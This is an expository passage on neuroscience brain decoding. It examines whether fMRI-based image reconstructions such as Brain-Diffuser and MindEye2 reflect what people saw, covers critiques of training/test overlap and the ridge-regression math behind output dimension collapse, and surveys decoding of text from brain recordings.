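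The problem is obvious when the library is small. In one test of the averaging method in *Neural encoding with unsupervised spiking convolutional neural network*, the library held only 2,000 images of handwritten sixes and nines, so the output would be made of sixes and nines whatever the person saw. But averaging the 15 best matches blurs the details on which they disagree, and that blur is a useful sign of uncertainty.

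A prior can also be a formula. *Gaussian mixture models and semantic gating improve reconstructions from human brain activity* describes images of handwritten characters as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, with different parts for different characters, and uses this mixture to infer the image. The result need not match any stored image, although the mixture still pulls it towards familiar characters. *Reconstructing visual experiences from brain activity evoked by natural movies* (2011) uses a sample of natural film clips as the prior for decoding film. *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity* (Shen, Horikawa and colleagues, 2019) instead adjusts the pixels of an image until its features match the decoded ones.

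Whether a library match should be called a reconstruction depends on how much detail the researchers claim to have recovered. Suppose they claim only that the person saw something round in the upper left. If the library has round things in every position, and plenty of other shapes, the choice depended on the recording, and calling it a reconstruction seems fair. If they claim to have recovered a particular face, the library would need many similar faces for the match to be good evidence of that.

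### When the difference is one of degree

Some sets of possible answers are small enough to list in full. If a person can only have seen one of ten digits, and the question is which one, then identifying the digit gives the whole answer and there is nothing more to reconstruct.

Horikawa and Kamitani (2015), in *Generic Decoding of Seen and Imagined Objects using Hierarchical Visual Features*, used a much longer list for objects. They trained decoders on brain recordings of people looking at photographs in 150 categories. The decoders predicted about 1,000 visual features of each type, which were compared with the average features of 15,372 categories. The test used 50 categories that were absent from training. A list this long covers much of what a person might name, so choosing from it comes close to naming the kind of object without a list. The choice is still a very coarse description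 of how the picture looked, since all leopards share one entry.

For identification to amount to reconstruction, a list of images must be dense as well as long. For any image the person might have seen, the list must contain a match as close as the researchers claim their decoder can get. It must also contain near-copies that differ by only slightly more than that, so that coarse information isn't enough to choose between them. Exact hits then become rare and matter little, so the score should measure the distance between the chosen image and the true one. The decoder also has to work on images unlike those in its training set, which Kamitani and colleagues say some early reconstruction studies did not test critically. Under these conditions, a decoder that chooses from the list recovers about as much as one that works without it, and they differ mostly in how the computer searches.

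The grid decoder of Miyawaki and colleagues can output every possible ten-by-ten grid, so when the person is looking at a grid, only the decoder's errors limit it. If the person looked at a photograph, it would still output a grid. Kay and colleagues' list of 1,000 photographs is too sparse, but their method would work with a denser one. A researcher could add copies of the target photograph, shifted, rotated or altered by various amounts, and find the smallest change at which the decoder still reliably picks the original. A reconstruction made with the same models and recordings could not be trusted to show any smaller difference.

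## Do realistic images made from brain scans show what a person saw?

Miyawaki and colleagues' grid decoder produced coarse images that anyone could check patch by patch against the original. Newer decoders turn brain scans into full-colour pictures that look like photographs. These usually show the right kind of scene, and often roughly the right layout, if the decoder's training set contained pictures similar to the one the person saw. Most of the finer detail probably comes from the image generator. When the training set contained nothing similar, the best-known methods tend to produce an equally realistic picture of something else.

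### How the pictures are made

Most of this work uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each spent up to 40 hours in a scanner looking at photographs from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a public collection of captioned everyday scenes. *Exploring The Visual Feature Space for Multimodal Neural Decoding* (2025) gives the usual split for each person as 8,859 pictures for training and 982 for testing.

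Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto published one of the best-known methods in 2023. Regression models use the brain activity to predict a compressed description of how the picture looks and the CLIP features of its captions. A network turns the compressed description into a rough, low-resolution picture. Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, then redraws that picture, guided by the caption features. Training requires real captions, but during testing the method receives only the scan.

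Brain-Diffuser, which Furkan Ozcelik and Rufin VanRullen also published in 2023, follows the same steps with a different diffusion model. It also decodes the CLIP features of the picture itself.

Both methods seemed to work well. Shirakawa and colleagues, who became the methods' main critics, reran Brain-Diffuser and confirmed that its outputs captured most of the layout and meaning of the test pictures. When they reran Takagi and Nishimoto's method, the pictures were slightly worse than the published ones but still had the right meaning.

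People can also match the outputs to the scans. *MindEye2* (2024), which introduced a later method of the same name, describes a test in which 58 raters chose between two of its outputs, one from the right scan and one from the scan of another test picture. They chose correctly 97.82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same paper reports 84.29% for Takagi and Nishimoto's original method. Both options came from the same generator, so realism alone can't explain these scores, but getting the category right could. By the formula in the second section, a decoder that detects only a picture's category, out of forty equally common ones, would score 98.75%.

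### Testing on unfamiliar pictures

Shirakawa and colleagues examined how much the test pictures in the Natural Scenes Dataset differ from the training pictures. They took the CLIP features of the captions and applied UMAP, which draws complicated data as a flat map with similar items close together. The map showed the roughly forty clusters mentioned earlier, each of which could be described by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The test pictures fell into the same clusters as the training pictures. Using DreamSim, a measure of how alike two pictures look to people, they also found training pictures that closely matched test pictures in layout as well as subject.

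A decoder can therefore do well on a new photograph of a tennis match by producing something like the tennis matches in its training set. The figure of forty is approximate, because the team judged it by eye from a map of captions, and a map of visual details might look different, but the overlap matters more than the exact number. Two of the dataset's makers, Kendrick Kay and Thomas Naselaris, write with two co-authors in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (2026) that such datasets don't allow strict tests on images unlike the training ones. To fill that gap, they have recorded responses to synthetic images.

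The generators may have a further advantage if their training data included the test pictures, which were new to the regression models. CLIP and diffusion models learn from vast numbers of images on the web, and Shirakawa and colleagues point out that these probably include COCO, the source of the test pictures.

To see what happens without the overlap, they trained both methods on Deeprecon, the dataset Shen and colleagues recorded for their 2019 study. Its natural test photographs come from categories absent from the training set, and its artificial shapes appear only in the test set. Deeprecon had no captions, so the team paid online workers to write five for each training picture.

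The outputs still looked realistic, but they resembled the targets much less than on the Natural Scenes Dataset. Even simple geometric shapes came out as realistic pictures that looked little like the originals. For comparison, the team ran iCNN, an older method by Shen and colleagues that matches features from VGG19, a 19-layer network trained to recognise objects. iCNN's outputs were less realistic, but they preserved the targets' main structures on both datasets.

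The amount of data could explain part of this failure. Deeprecon has about 8,000 recordings per person, compared with 30,000 in the Natural Scenes Dataset, and its scanner had a weaker magnet. iCNN worked on the smaller dataset, but other methods might need more data. The comparison also used only one person from each dataset, and the team judged the pictures by eye.

Another of their tests avoids the problem by using only the Natural Scenes Dataset. The team divided the pictures into forty clusters and removed one cluster at a time from training, so that the decoder had to handle pictures of skiing, for example, without having trained on any. As a control, they trained it on the same number of pictures without removing the cluster. They then checked which cluster's average was closest to the decoded CLIP features.

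With the cluster removed, the decoder's accuracy at picking the right cluster was often 0%. Guessing would give 2.5%, so the features consistently landed in the wrong clusters, which noise alone would not explain. Yet pairwise accuracy on the same pictures was often above chance.

Both results can be true. A decoder that places a skiing picture among the surfing pictures has the wrong sport, but its output is probably still closer to skiing than to a plate of food, so it identifies the picture correctly when the food is the only alternative. The next section explains why regression pulls the decoder's output towards the training categories.

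### Finding one picture among 8,860

The decoded features may not be specific enough to single out the test picture, even when it belongs to a familiar category. For one person, Shirakawa and colleagues compared the features decoded from each test scan with the true features of the test picture and all 8,859 training pictures. They counted the decoder as successful only if the test picture was the closest match.

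Brain-Diffuser's CLIP features succeeded almost 0% of the time for both captions and pictures. The VGG19 features that iCNN uses had moderate success.

A score near zero on such a long list is weaker evidence against a decoder than it seems. In the bell-curve model from the second section, a decoder with 90% pairwise accuracy would find the right picture among 8,860 only about 3% of the time. The training pictures are also harder to reject than random ones, because many resemble the test picture and the regression was trained on them. But including them makes the test useful for detecting a decoder that mostly returns blends of its training pictures. The VGG19 result also shows that the task is possible with these scans. The decoded CLIP features may still contain some information about the individual picture, but not enough to distinguish it from similar training pictures.

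### Convincing pictures from shuffled scans

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five images for each test picture and showed the one that most resembled it, according to several image-recognition networks. Because this selection uses the test picture itself, it can make the output look better even if the scan contributed nothing.

Shirakawa and colleagues demonstrated this by shuffling each voxel's values separately across the test pictures, which destroyed any link between a scan and the picture that evoked it. They fed the shuffled data to the trained regression models, generated five images and kept the best. Some of the results looked convincing, even when both the visual features and the caption features came from shuffled data.

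These examples show that selection can produce a good match from nothing, but not how often it does. If the outputs fell at random into forty equally common categories, about 25 of the 982 test pictures would get an output in the right category even without selection. Choosing the best of five outputs would then favour one with a layout similar to the test picture's, and a paper's figure needs only a handful of examples.

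The finding doesn't apply to everything the two methods produced. The Brain-Diffuser paper made no such selection, and in a later report Takagi and Nishimoto showed three randomly chosen images out of the five. The clusters and the holdout results don't depend on selection either.

### What the generator does with perfect features

A reconstruction can fail because the decoded features are wrong, or because the generator can't rebuild the picture even from the right ones. The *recovery check* separates these problems by giving the generator the target picture's true features instead of features decoded from the brain. The result is the best the method could achieve with a perfect scan and a perfect regression.

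Shirakawa and colleagues found that both text-guided methods produced pictures that had the right meaning but did not closely resemble the originals. If the photograph showed a particular giraffe, these generators would not have produced that giraffe even with better brain data. iCNN's pictures did closely resemble the originals.

The team then tested each part of Brain-Diffuser separately. The compressed visual features restored the original image well, but the pictures the diffusion model made from the CLIP features differed a lot from it. So the early part of the method preserves information about layout, and the diffusion step changes it.

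Passing the check is necessary for faithful reconstruction but doesn't guarantee it, because the features also have to be predictable from brain activity. The result also depends on what the generator adds. Working from single layers of VGG19, the team could recover recognisable pictures up to about the 11th layer by adjusting pixels alone, and up to the 15th with a generator that had learned what natural images look like. Some of the extra detail presumably came from what the generator had learned.

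Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the realistic pictures are largely a combination of classification into trained categories and *hallucination*, meaning plausible detail that the generator makes up. They suggest calling such pictures visualisations of decoded meaning. That name fits the caption features well, but it may understate what Brain-Diffuser recovers, because its other features can also carry information about layout.

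### Evidence from other groups

The critics have a stake in the comparison. Yukiyasu Kamitani and Kei Majima co-wrote both the 2019 paper that introduced iCNN and the critique that found iCNN more faithful, and Deeprecon comes from Kamitani's laboratory. This doesn't make their tests wrong, and others can easily repeat the shuffled-data and recovery checks. But results from groups without a competing method deserve extra weight.

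*BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the scan reconstruction methods need. The researchers put a bottleneck between the brain data and the latent features, using a linear mapping that reduced about 14,000 voxels to a short list of numbers. The rest of the method had to work from that list. They trained the mapping for each list length to keep whatever helped the reconstruction most.

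With only 50 numbers, Brain-Diffuser kept 75% of its original score on DreamSim, 95% on CLIP similarity, 89% on pixel correlation and 100% on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. Takagi and Nishimoto's method showed a similar trend. The 50 numbers were also partly redundant, since about 16 independent dimensions accounted for 95% of their variation, compared with 2,257 for the original brain data.

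Mayo and colleagues also measured a floor and a ceiling for each score. For the floor, they trained the same system on random numbers instead of scans. For the ceiling, they supplied the true features, as in the recovery check. Brain-Diffuser's CLIP similarity was about 0.48 with random numbers and 0.88 with the true features, so the system could reach more than half of the best possible score without any brain data. Its pixel correlation ranged from about 0.05 to 0.7, which supports the finding that the method can preserve a good deal of the layout if its features are right.

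Fifty numbers can convey more than a category. If each of the 16 independent dimensions could take just two distinguishable values, they could distinguish 65,536 pictures. Neighbouring voxels also tend to respond alike, so some of the compression probably removes repetition and noise. Mayo and colleagues measured the information these methods use, and the scans may contain more.

The bottleneck analysis also suggests that the methods do more than classify. Brightness, contrast and edge strength could be recovered with a small bottleneck, while the category of the main object needed a larger one. Most of the weight was on early visual cortex, which responds to simple visual features. Brain-Diffuser therefore seems to use coarse visual information as well as categories. But a signal this narrow is unlikely to specify details such as the texture of an animal's fur or the leaves on a tree.

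### Do newer methods do better?

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, repeated the category-removal test with Brain-Diffuser and two newer methods, MindEye2 and Brain-IT. To remove animals from the training data, for example, they used COCO's labels to exclude every picture that contained one, even in the background. They did this for twelve broad categories and four people, then tested the decoders on pictures from the missing category.

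They scored the outputs with the usual pairwise test, using CLIP features. They also ran object detectors on the outputs to check whether each contained the object in the original, so if the original showed a zebra, the output had to contain a zebra to pass.

| Method | Pairwise score, category in training | Pairwise score, category removed | Objects recovered, category in training | Objects recovered, category removed |
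|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 91.7% | 82.5% | 33.0% | 7.3% |
| MindEye2 | 93.0% | 83.5% | 44.3% | 9.6% |
| Brain-IT | 95.0% | 91.9% | 49.5% | 31.2% |

When a category of pictures was left out of a person's training data, MindEye2 recovered fewer than a quarter of the objects it had recovered before, but its pairwise score still looked respectable. Removing the same number of random pictures from outside the category made almost no difference, so a smaller training set doesn't explain the loss. MindEye2 and Brain-IT had even trained on scans of other people looking at the missing category.

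Brain-IT did much better, keeping about 63% of its object recovery, so the criticism of the 2023 methods applies less strongly to at least one later method. Kim and colleagues also reduced the losses in all three decoders by adding artificial scans, which an encoding model predicted for pictures of the missing category. This recovered between 37% and 87% of the lost performance, depending on the method and measure.

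Even when an object's category was in the training data, Brain-IT's outputs contained the right object only about half the time, while its pairwise score was 95%. Object detectors make mistakes, and a small object in the background is harder to recover than the main subject, but someone who read only the pairwise score would still expect the right object to appear far more often.

### Pictures that people imagine

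Imagined pictures are harder to decode because they evoke weaker and less detailed activity in early visual cortex.

Shen and colleagues tried in 2019 to reconstruct pictures that people had memorised beforehand and then recalled when they saw a word. They obtained rough but recognisable versions of imagined shapes, but reported that imagined photographs did not come out well. According to Zhang and colleagues, human raters matched the shapes to the right one of two images 83.2% of the time, while a pixel comparison did so 51.9% of the time, which is close to chance. The measured accuracy of the critics' own method on imagined shapes therefore depends heavily on how the images are compared.

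In 2024, Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima reported better results from the same recordings. They extended iCNN by adding CLIP features to the targets and random noise to the search for a matching image. For imagined photographs, their pairwise accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 50.4% when they reran iCNN. *The Mainichi*, a Japanese newspaper, reported "record 75% accuracy" in a headline, a phrase that omits the 50% expected from guessing.

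Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, reanalysed the study by Koide-Majima and colleagues using its published code. One of their main objections was that the study scored its images on the same features that its method optimised. If the decoded features are enough to pick the right target in 75% of pairs, an image adjusted to match them will do about as well in that feature space, whatever it looks like. The score then mostly measures how accurate the decoded features were before any image was made.

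The reanalysis tested this on ten photographs and three people, using the experiment described in the second section. Images made from the decoded CLIP features alone looked quite unlike the targets and scored near chance on pixels, but scored about 75% in CLIP space. The similarity to the published 75.6% is a coincidence, since the original method also used VGG19 features. The control shows that a score of that size can occur without visual resemblance, though it doesn't prove that the original score was entirely circular.

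The team also questioned how the study's published pictures had been chosen. The main figures came from one of the three participants, and the other two participants' pictures, in the supplement, looked worse. When the team ran the code for pictures that the paper had not shown, the reconstructions were also worse. Repeated runs on the same scan gave noticeably different images, which did not consistently match the best published examples. The team suspects that the original researchers selected their better results, but it could not observe how they chose them.

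The two additions to iCNN seemed to contribute little. The team removed each one separately, then both together, and compared the results using measures the method had not optimised. No version was consistently best. The noisy search changed pixel values by an average of only 4.89 on a scale from 0 to 255.

These criticisms come with the same conflict of interest as before, because the group uses the reanalysis to defend the originality and performance of its own method. Kamitani and Shirakawa also disclose that the reanalysis is a preprint under review. Unusually, Majima co-wrote the criticised study as well as the original iCNN paper and the 2024 critique of text-guided methods. The CLIP-only experiment is the most persuasive part, since it doesn't require anyone to judge which pictures look best.

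*NSD-Imagery* (Kneeland and colleagues, 2025) tested decoders on scans of people from the Natural Scenes Dataset as they looked at or imagined six simple shapes and six complex scenes. The decoders had trained only on scans of people looking at pictures. Raters saw the target and two outputs of the same method, one from the right scan and one from a scan for another target of the same type. Zhang and colleagues combine the results with those of *MIRAGE*, a method designed to work on imagined pictures. The table shows how often raters chose the output from the right scan, with chance at 50%.

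| Method | Shapes, seen | Shapes, imagined | Scenes, seen | Scenes, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 80.8% | 73.9% | 87.7% | 83.2% |
| MindEye1 | 79.3% | 71.0% | 89.3% | 82.3% |
| MindEye2 | 75.5% | 50.2% | 90.6% | 64.8% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8% | 68.2% | 88.5% | 82.7% |
| iCNN | 75.9% | 66.8% | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49.0% | 57.3% | 50.2% | 48.3% |

MindEye2 had the best score for scenes people saw but did no better than chance on shapes they imagined, while its predecessor, MindEye1, did well on both. Kneeland and colleagues found that simple linear decoders and decoders that combine several types of features carried over better to imagined pictures, while complex decoders tended to fit the seen pictures too closely. A high score on seen pictures is therefore a poor guide to how well a method will work on imagined ones.

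In the table, the critics' preferred method, iCNN, beat Brain-Diffuser by only four percentage points on seen shapes and trailed it by fifteen on seen scenes. iCNN's advantage in faithfulness did not carry over to this test, possibly because raters rewarded the right subject over the right shapes and positions, which would favour text-guided methods. Takagi and Nishimoto's method was at or near chance throughout, far below its earlier 84%. The seen pictures came from a separate scanning session, and changes between sessions may have made all the decoders less accurate.

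The 83% accuracy on imagined scenes is impressive for such a weak signal, but each distractor was one of only five other scenes, so an output that showed only the right kind of place could be matched to the correct scene in most comparisons. The participants had also memorised the pictures and had seen five of the six scenes repeatedly in earlier sessions.

Zhang and colleagues found that every study that scored reconstructions of imagined pictures against an image had asked people to remember a picture. When someone imagines a new scene from a word, there is usually no original to compare with the reconstruction. NSD-Imagery includes six such words, and for these the raters could only judge which picture fitted the word better.

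## Why do decoders fall back on the categories they were trained on?

When Shirakawa and colleagues removed one cluster of pictures from the training data, their decoder usually placed brain scans of people viewing those pictures in one of the remaining clusters. Much of this is due to the regression that translates brain activity into latent features. Every output of the regression is a mixture of the training pictures' features, even though it can take infinitely many values. If no such mixture describes skiing, for example, the decoder can't produce a description of it from any scan. Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse*.

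### Every prediction is a mixture

Linear regression predicts each latent feature as a weighted sum of voxel values. Many brain decoders use *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on the training data plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty keeps noise in the scans from producing extreme weights.

Suppose the training set has n pictures, and write y₁ to yₙ for their lists of features. For a new scan, ridge regression predicts the features

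ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ

Each multiplier is a single number that depends on how the new scan relates to the training scans. In matrix notation, the vector of multipliers is m = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x, where x is the new scan, the rows of X are the training scans, λ sets the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. The pictures' features don't appear in this formula, so the same n multipliers apply to every feature. The prediction is therefore a sum of multiples of the training descriptions. The set of all such sums is called the *span* of those descriptions, and even a perfect scan can't produce a prediction outside it.

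For example, suppose a description has three features, which record how much of a picture is animal, food and snow. Every training picture shows either a dog, (1, 0, 0), or a meal, (0, 1, 0). The person in the scanner now looks at a ski slope, (0, 0, 1). If the multipliers for the dog pictures add up to 0.7 and those for the meals to 0.3, the prediction is

0.7 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1, 0) = (0.7, 0.3, 0)

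The snow feature is 0 whatever the multipliers are. The sum of squared differences from the prediction is 0.18 for a dog, 0.98 for a meal and 1.58 for a ski slope, so the decoder reports a dog.

The ski slope could still come closest if both totals were negative, but regression software usually prevents this by fitting an *intercept*, a constant added to every prediction. The animal and food features add up to 1 in every training picture, so with an intercept they also add up to 1 in every prediction. At least one of them is then 0.5 or more, so the ski slope never comes closest.

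Real features are rarely exactly 0 throughout a training set, since a few of the dogs will be standing in snow, but noise produces much the same result. Suppose one voxel measures the snow feature plus noise. Its best weight is S/(S + N), where S is the variance of the feature across the training pictures and N is the variance of the noise. If S is 0.01 and N is 0.25, the weight is about 0.04, so the decoder predicts a snow value of about 0.04 for a ski slope whose true value is 1. If the training pictures varied more in snow, with S equal to 1, the prediction would be 0.8.

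### How variety in training helps

Shirakawa and colleagues simulated this effect. They generated latent features in clusters, turned them into artificial brain activity with a fixed set of random weights, and added noise. They then trained a ridge regression to recover the features and tested it on a cluster absent from training. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the centre of the new cluster than to that of any training cluster.

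With few training clusters, the decoder's accuracy was perfect on familiar clusters but 0% on the new one. Accuracy on the new cluster rose as training clusters were added, until it matched accuracy on the familiar ones. The amount of data stayed fixed at 500,000 samples, so the improvement came only from the greater variety of clusters. Each added cluster also gave the decoder another wrong answer to reject, which makes the improvement more impressive.

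The samples in each cluster were scattered around its centre, so half a million of them would span the whole feature space. So a strict limit on the span can't explain the 0%, and the shrinkage caused by noise is a more likely cause. More scatter within clusters helped the decoder with new clusters, until the clusters overlapped too much to tell apart.

The team also measured how many clusters the decoder needed to get more than half of the new samples right. This number grew roughly in proportion to the number of features, whereas it would grow exponentially if the training data had to include every combination of features. Twenty features that can each be high or low have about a million combinations, but about twenty suitably different examples are enough to span them.

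In the earlier example, a third kind of picture would be enough. Suppose the training set also contains dogs in snow, described as (0.5, 0, 0.5). A ski slope is now within reach, although none appeared in training:

2 × (0.5, 0, 0.5) − 1 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 1)

Zero-shot prediction can work this way, with the decoder learning the parts from familiar pictures and combining them in new ways. As with Miyawaki and colleagues' grids, the brain must also respond to the parts in a roughly additive way. The simulated brain activity was designed to be additive, so the proportional growth is probably optimistic for real scans. Even so, the roughly forty clusters in the Natural Scenes Dataset are few compared with the hundreds of numbers in a CLIP description.

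### When there are too few pictures

*Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2026) showed that collapse can also occur when the training pictures are varied but too few. The n training descriptions span at most n dimensions. Deeprecon has 1,200 training pictures, while iCNN uses VGG19 features with about a million numbers per picture. Many of those numbers are redundant, but the predictions still cover only a small part of the space.

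To measure the effect, the team calculated the point in the span closest to a test picture's true features. No ridge regression trained on the training pictures can do better, however good the scanner. By Pythagoras' theorem, a prediction's squared error equals its squared distance from this best point plus the squared distance from the best point to the true features. Better brain data can reduce only the first part. For the ski slope, leaving the intercept aside, the best point is (0, 0, 0). The prediction of (0.7, 0.3, 0) has a squared error of 1.58, of which only 0.58 is avoidable.

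Otsuka and colleagues applied this to Deeprecon, using ridge-type regression in place of iCNN's usual translator. The unavoidable part made up 70% of the error for natural photographs and 40% for artificial shapes. It grew as they cut the training set from 1,200 pictures to 150, and it remained large when the training and test pictures shared categories. The unavoidable part made up an even higher share of the error with Brain-Diffuser's features.

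When the team fed the best points to a generator with only a weak prior, the pictures came out blurred. Brain-Diffuser's generator turned those points into photorealistic pictures that still differed from the targets, so a viewer would have no sign that anything was missing.

Researchers need only the training and test pictures to calculate the best point, so they can check a set of stimuli before scanning anyone. But the calculation measures error in the features, and a smaller feature error doesn't always give a more accurate reconstruction.

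### Predicting each feature from a few voxels

The mixture formula holds because the decoder predicts every feature from the same voxels. In sparse regression, the decoder instead selects a separate, small group of voxels for each feature, so the multipliers differ from feature to feature and the prediction can leave the span.

Suppose there are only two training pictures, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and each of three voxels responds to one feature. In both pictures the third feature equals the sum of the first two, so the same is true of every prediction from ridge regression without an intercept. Ridge therefore decodes a noise-free scan of (0, 0, 1) as about (0.33, 0.33, 0.67). A sparse decoder that uses only the matching voxel for each feature gets (0, 0, 1) exactly, but two pictures are far too few to identify the matching voxels. Sparse regression also can't help if a feature was 0 in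 every training picture, as snow was in the first example, because the training data then don't show which voxels respond to it.

Otsuka and colleagues worked out when selecting voxels pays off. Their model has d inputs (the voxels) and d features. The inputs are independent of one another, and each feature is the sum of a random fraction a of them, all equally weighted, plus noise with standard deviation σ. The signal in each feature has a variance of 1. The decoder has n training examples, and γ = n/d is the *data scale*. For each feature it selects a fraction p of the inputs, which includes a fraction h of the relevant ones (the *hit rate*), and then runs ridge regression on the selected inputs with the best possible penalty. For large n and d, the average squared error per feature is

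R ≈ u × {1 + [b + √(b² + 4ρ²t)] / (2ρ)}

where

- u = 1 − h + σ² is the noise plus the signal from relevant inputs that the selection missed
- t = h/u is the ratio of usable signal to that noise
- ρ = p/γ is the number of selected inputs per training example
- b = t(ρ − 1) − ρ

Ordinary ridge regression is the case where p and h are both 1. With one training example for every five inputs (γ = 0.2) and little noise (σ = 0.1), its error is 0.81, only slightly better than the 1.01 from predicting the average every time.

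A simple filter can select inputs by keeping those most strongly correlated with the feature in the training data. How well it works depends on the typical correlation of a relevant input divided by the size of the chance correlations, which equals √(γ/(a(1 + σ²))). If 1% of the inputs are relevant and noise is low, this ratio is about 4.4. Keeping the top 2% of inputs then catches 97% of the relevant ones, and the error falls from 0.81 to 0.04.

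Brain scans are much noisier. Otsuka and colleagues take σ = 5 as a rough value for fMRI, based on how much responses vary when the same picture is repeated. At that noise level, the ratio falls to about 0.9, and the top 2% of inputs include only about 7% of the relevant ones. Both methods have an error of about 26, of which 25 is noise that no decoder can predict, and both recover less than 1% of the remaining signal.

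On real scans from Deeprecon, sparse regression reduced the error slightly for VGG19 features and not at all for CLIP features. One reason is noise, and another is that sparse regression needs each feature to depend on only a few voxels. That is plausible for local image features, such as the patches in Miyawaki and colleagues' grids, but less so for CLIP, which spreads information across many numbers. Real voxels are also correlated with their neighbours. In simulations with correlated inputs and plenty of data, the error was higher than the formula predicted, probably because the filter chose the wrong inputs.

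The research comes from Kamitani's group, whose own iCNN uses sparse regression, so it had little incentive to report such small gains. The group also notes that iCNN's pictures are sharper partly because its generator improved. Sparse regression removes the strict limit on what a decoder can express, but current scans are too noisy for this to help much.

### Do nonlinear decoders escape?

Many newer methods replace the linear regression with a neural network, which can learn more complicated relationships between scans and features. But the network's output can still be a mixture of training descriptions. Many networks end in a linear layer, which computes every output feature as a weighted sum of the same hidden units. If training fully minimises the squared error plus a penalty on that layer's weights, the layer is a ridge regression on hidden units instead of voxels. The earlier layers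 change the multipliers on the training descriptions, but the output is still a weighted sum of those descriptions.

Otsuka and colleagues make a related argument about networks in the *neural tangent kernel* regime, a mathematical limit in which very wide networks behave like kernel regression. Kernel regression can fit curves, but its predictions are still mixtures of the training targets. Neither argument applies to every decoder, since some are trained with other objectives or are stopped before reaching the minimum. Otsuka and colleagues leave open whether nonlinear decoders can achieve genuine zero-shot prediction.

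The experimental evidence is mixed. In Kim and colleagues' category-removal test, MindEye2, which is nonlinear, lost much more of its ability to recover objects than Brain-IT did. Both had trained on scans of other people viewing the missing category, so the category's features were among their training targets. A limited span therefore can't fully explain MindEye2's loss. MindEye2 may have failed to apply what it learned from other people's brains to a new person's responses.

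Noise can also put complex decoders at a disadvantage. For imagined pictures, *MIRAGE* reports that ridge regression consistently outperformed the networks from the MindEye methods.

### A limited decoder or a limited test

Another three-feature example shows how a collapsed decoder can mistake skiing for surfing and still pass an easy test. Suppose the features are sport, food and snow, and the training pictures show surfing, (1, 0, 0), and meals, (0, 1, 0). A skiing picture is (0.6, 0, 0.8). With a perfect scan and no intercept, the best prediction the decoder can make is (0.6, 0, 0), because it can't predict snow when no training picture contained any.

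| Candidate | Squared distance from the prediction |
|---|---|
| Surfing (1, 0, 0) | 0.16 |
| Skiing (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.64 |
| Meal (0, 1, 0) | 1.36 |

In a pairwise test, the decoder correctly picks skiing over a meal but fails when the alternative is surfing. Adding surfing to the candidate set reveals the problem, but only different training data or a different decoder could supply the missing feature.

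In other cases, a decoder may be able to describe new content but is never tested on any. Shirakawa and colleagues list several studies whose test items came from the same categories as the training items. One reconstructed music from fMRI using 540 pieces in ten genres, with the same genres in training and test. Another used EEG recordings of people looking at 2,000 images from 40 categories, which were also shared. The team didn't rerun these decoders, so the overlap doesn't show that they had collapsed onto the training categories, only that their scores can't rule it out.

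Training and test sets can overlap in less obvious ways than sharing a category. When Shirakawa and colleagues compared the film clips from the 2011 study of natural movies, they found that 37 of the 48 test scenes contained frames nearly identical to frames in the training set, probably because the original researchers had split continuous footage between the two sets.

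## Is text decoded from brain signals read out or chosen?

A language model can turn almost any input into a fluent sentence. How much of a decoded sentence comes from the brain depends on the recording method and on how restricted the output is. A paralysed man with electrodes implanted in the brain area that controls speech now writes sentences of his own choosing, not limited to a list. Recordings from outside the skull mostly support only choosing text from a list. Several systems presented as turning EEG into free text have scored no better on EEG than on random noise.

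### Fifty sentences or fifty words

The most restricted systems choose among sentences they were trained on. In *Machine translation of cortical activity to text with an encoder–decoder framework*, Makin, Moses and Chang (2020) worked with four epilepsy patients who had electrode grids on the surface of the brain. Each patient read a set of 30 or 50 sentences aloud several times. A neural network learned to turn the recordings into words and was tested on another reading of the same sentences. For one patient, the word error rate was about 3%, lower than the 5% typical of professional transcribers working from audio.

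The small set of sentences made decoding much easier. Identifying one of 50 equally likely sentences requires 5.6 bits of information. The sentences averaged nine words from a vocabulary of about 250, and identifying nine words chosen freely from that vocabulary would require about 72 bits. The network could in principle produce any sequence of words from its vocabulary, but its mistakes often included phrases or whole sentences from elsewhere in the training set.

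The network still did more than sort recordings into 50 categories. When Makin and colleagues added 410 other sentences to one patient's training data, errors on the original 50 fell by 31%, which suggests that the network had learned something about individual words. The extra sentences didn't help another patient, however, and the team did not test the network on new sentences. When they replaced the recordings with noise of the same length and retrained the network, the error rate rose to about 100%, so the network had not recognised each sentence by its duration alone.

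A fixed vocabulary is more open because the words can form new sentences. *Decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings* (Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 implant by Moses and colleagues that let a person who could not speak communicate using a vocabulary of 50 words, with a median word error rate of 25.6%.

Decoding even 50 words is difficult without surgery. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (2025) reports that a decoder's first choice was right 20% of the time with a 50-word vocabulary, compared with 39.5% for an implant and 2% for guessing. Participants in the non-invasive study were perceiving words, which is a different task from trying to speak, and the decoder needed the timing of each word. The decoded sentences often had no clear meaning. Averaging several brain responses to the same word raised accuracy quickly,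 but a person in conversation says each word only once.

### Finding a speech segment in a long list

Défossez and colleagues used a much longer list. They analysed EEG or magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of 169 people listening to speech. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Their network converts three seconds of recording into latent features of speech, then compares these with the features of every three-second segment in the test set.

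On the best MEG dataset, the correct segment ranked first out of 1,594 candidates in 44% of cases and was in the top ten in 72.5%. On an EEG dataset with 2,604 candidates, it was in the top ten in 19.1% of cases. *Decoding speech perception from non-invasive brain recordings*, the version published in 2023, reports accuracy of up to 80% in the best participants.

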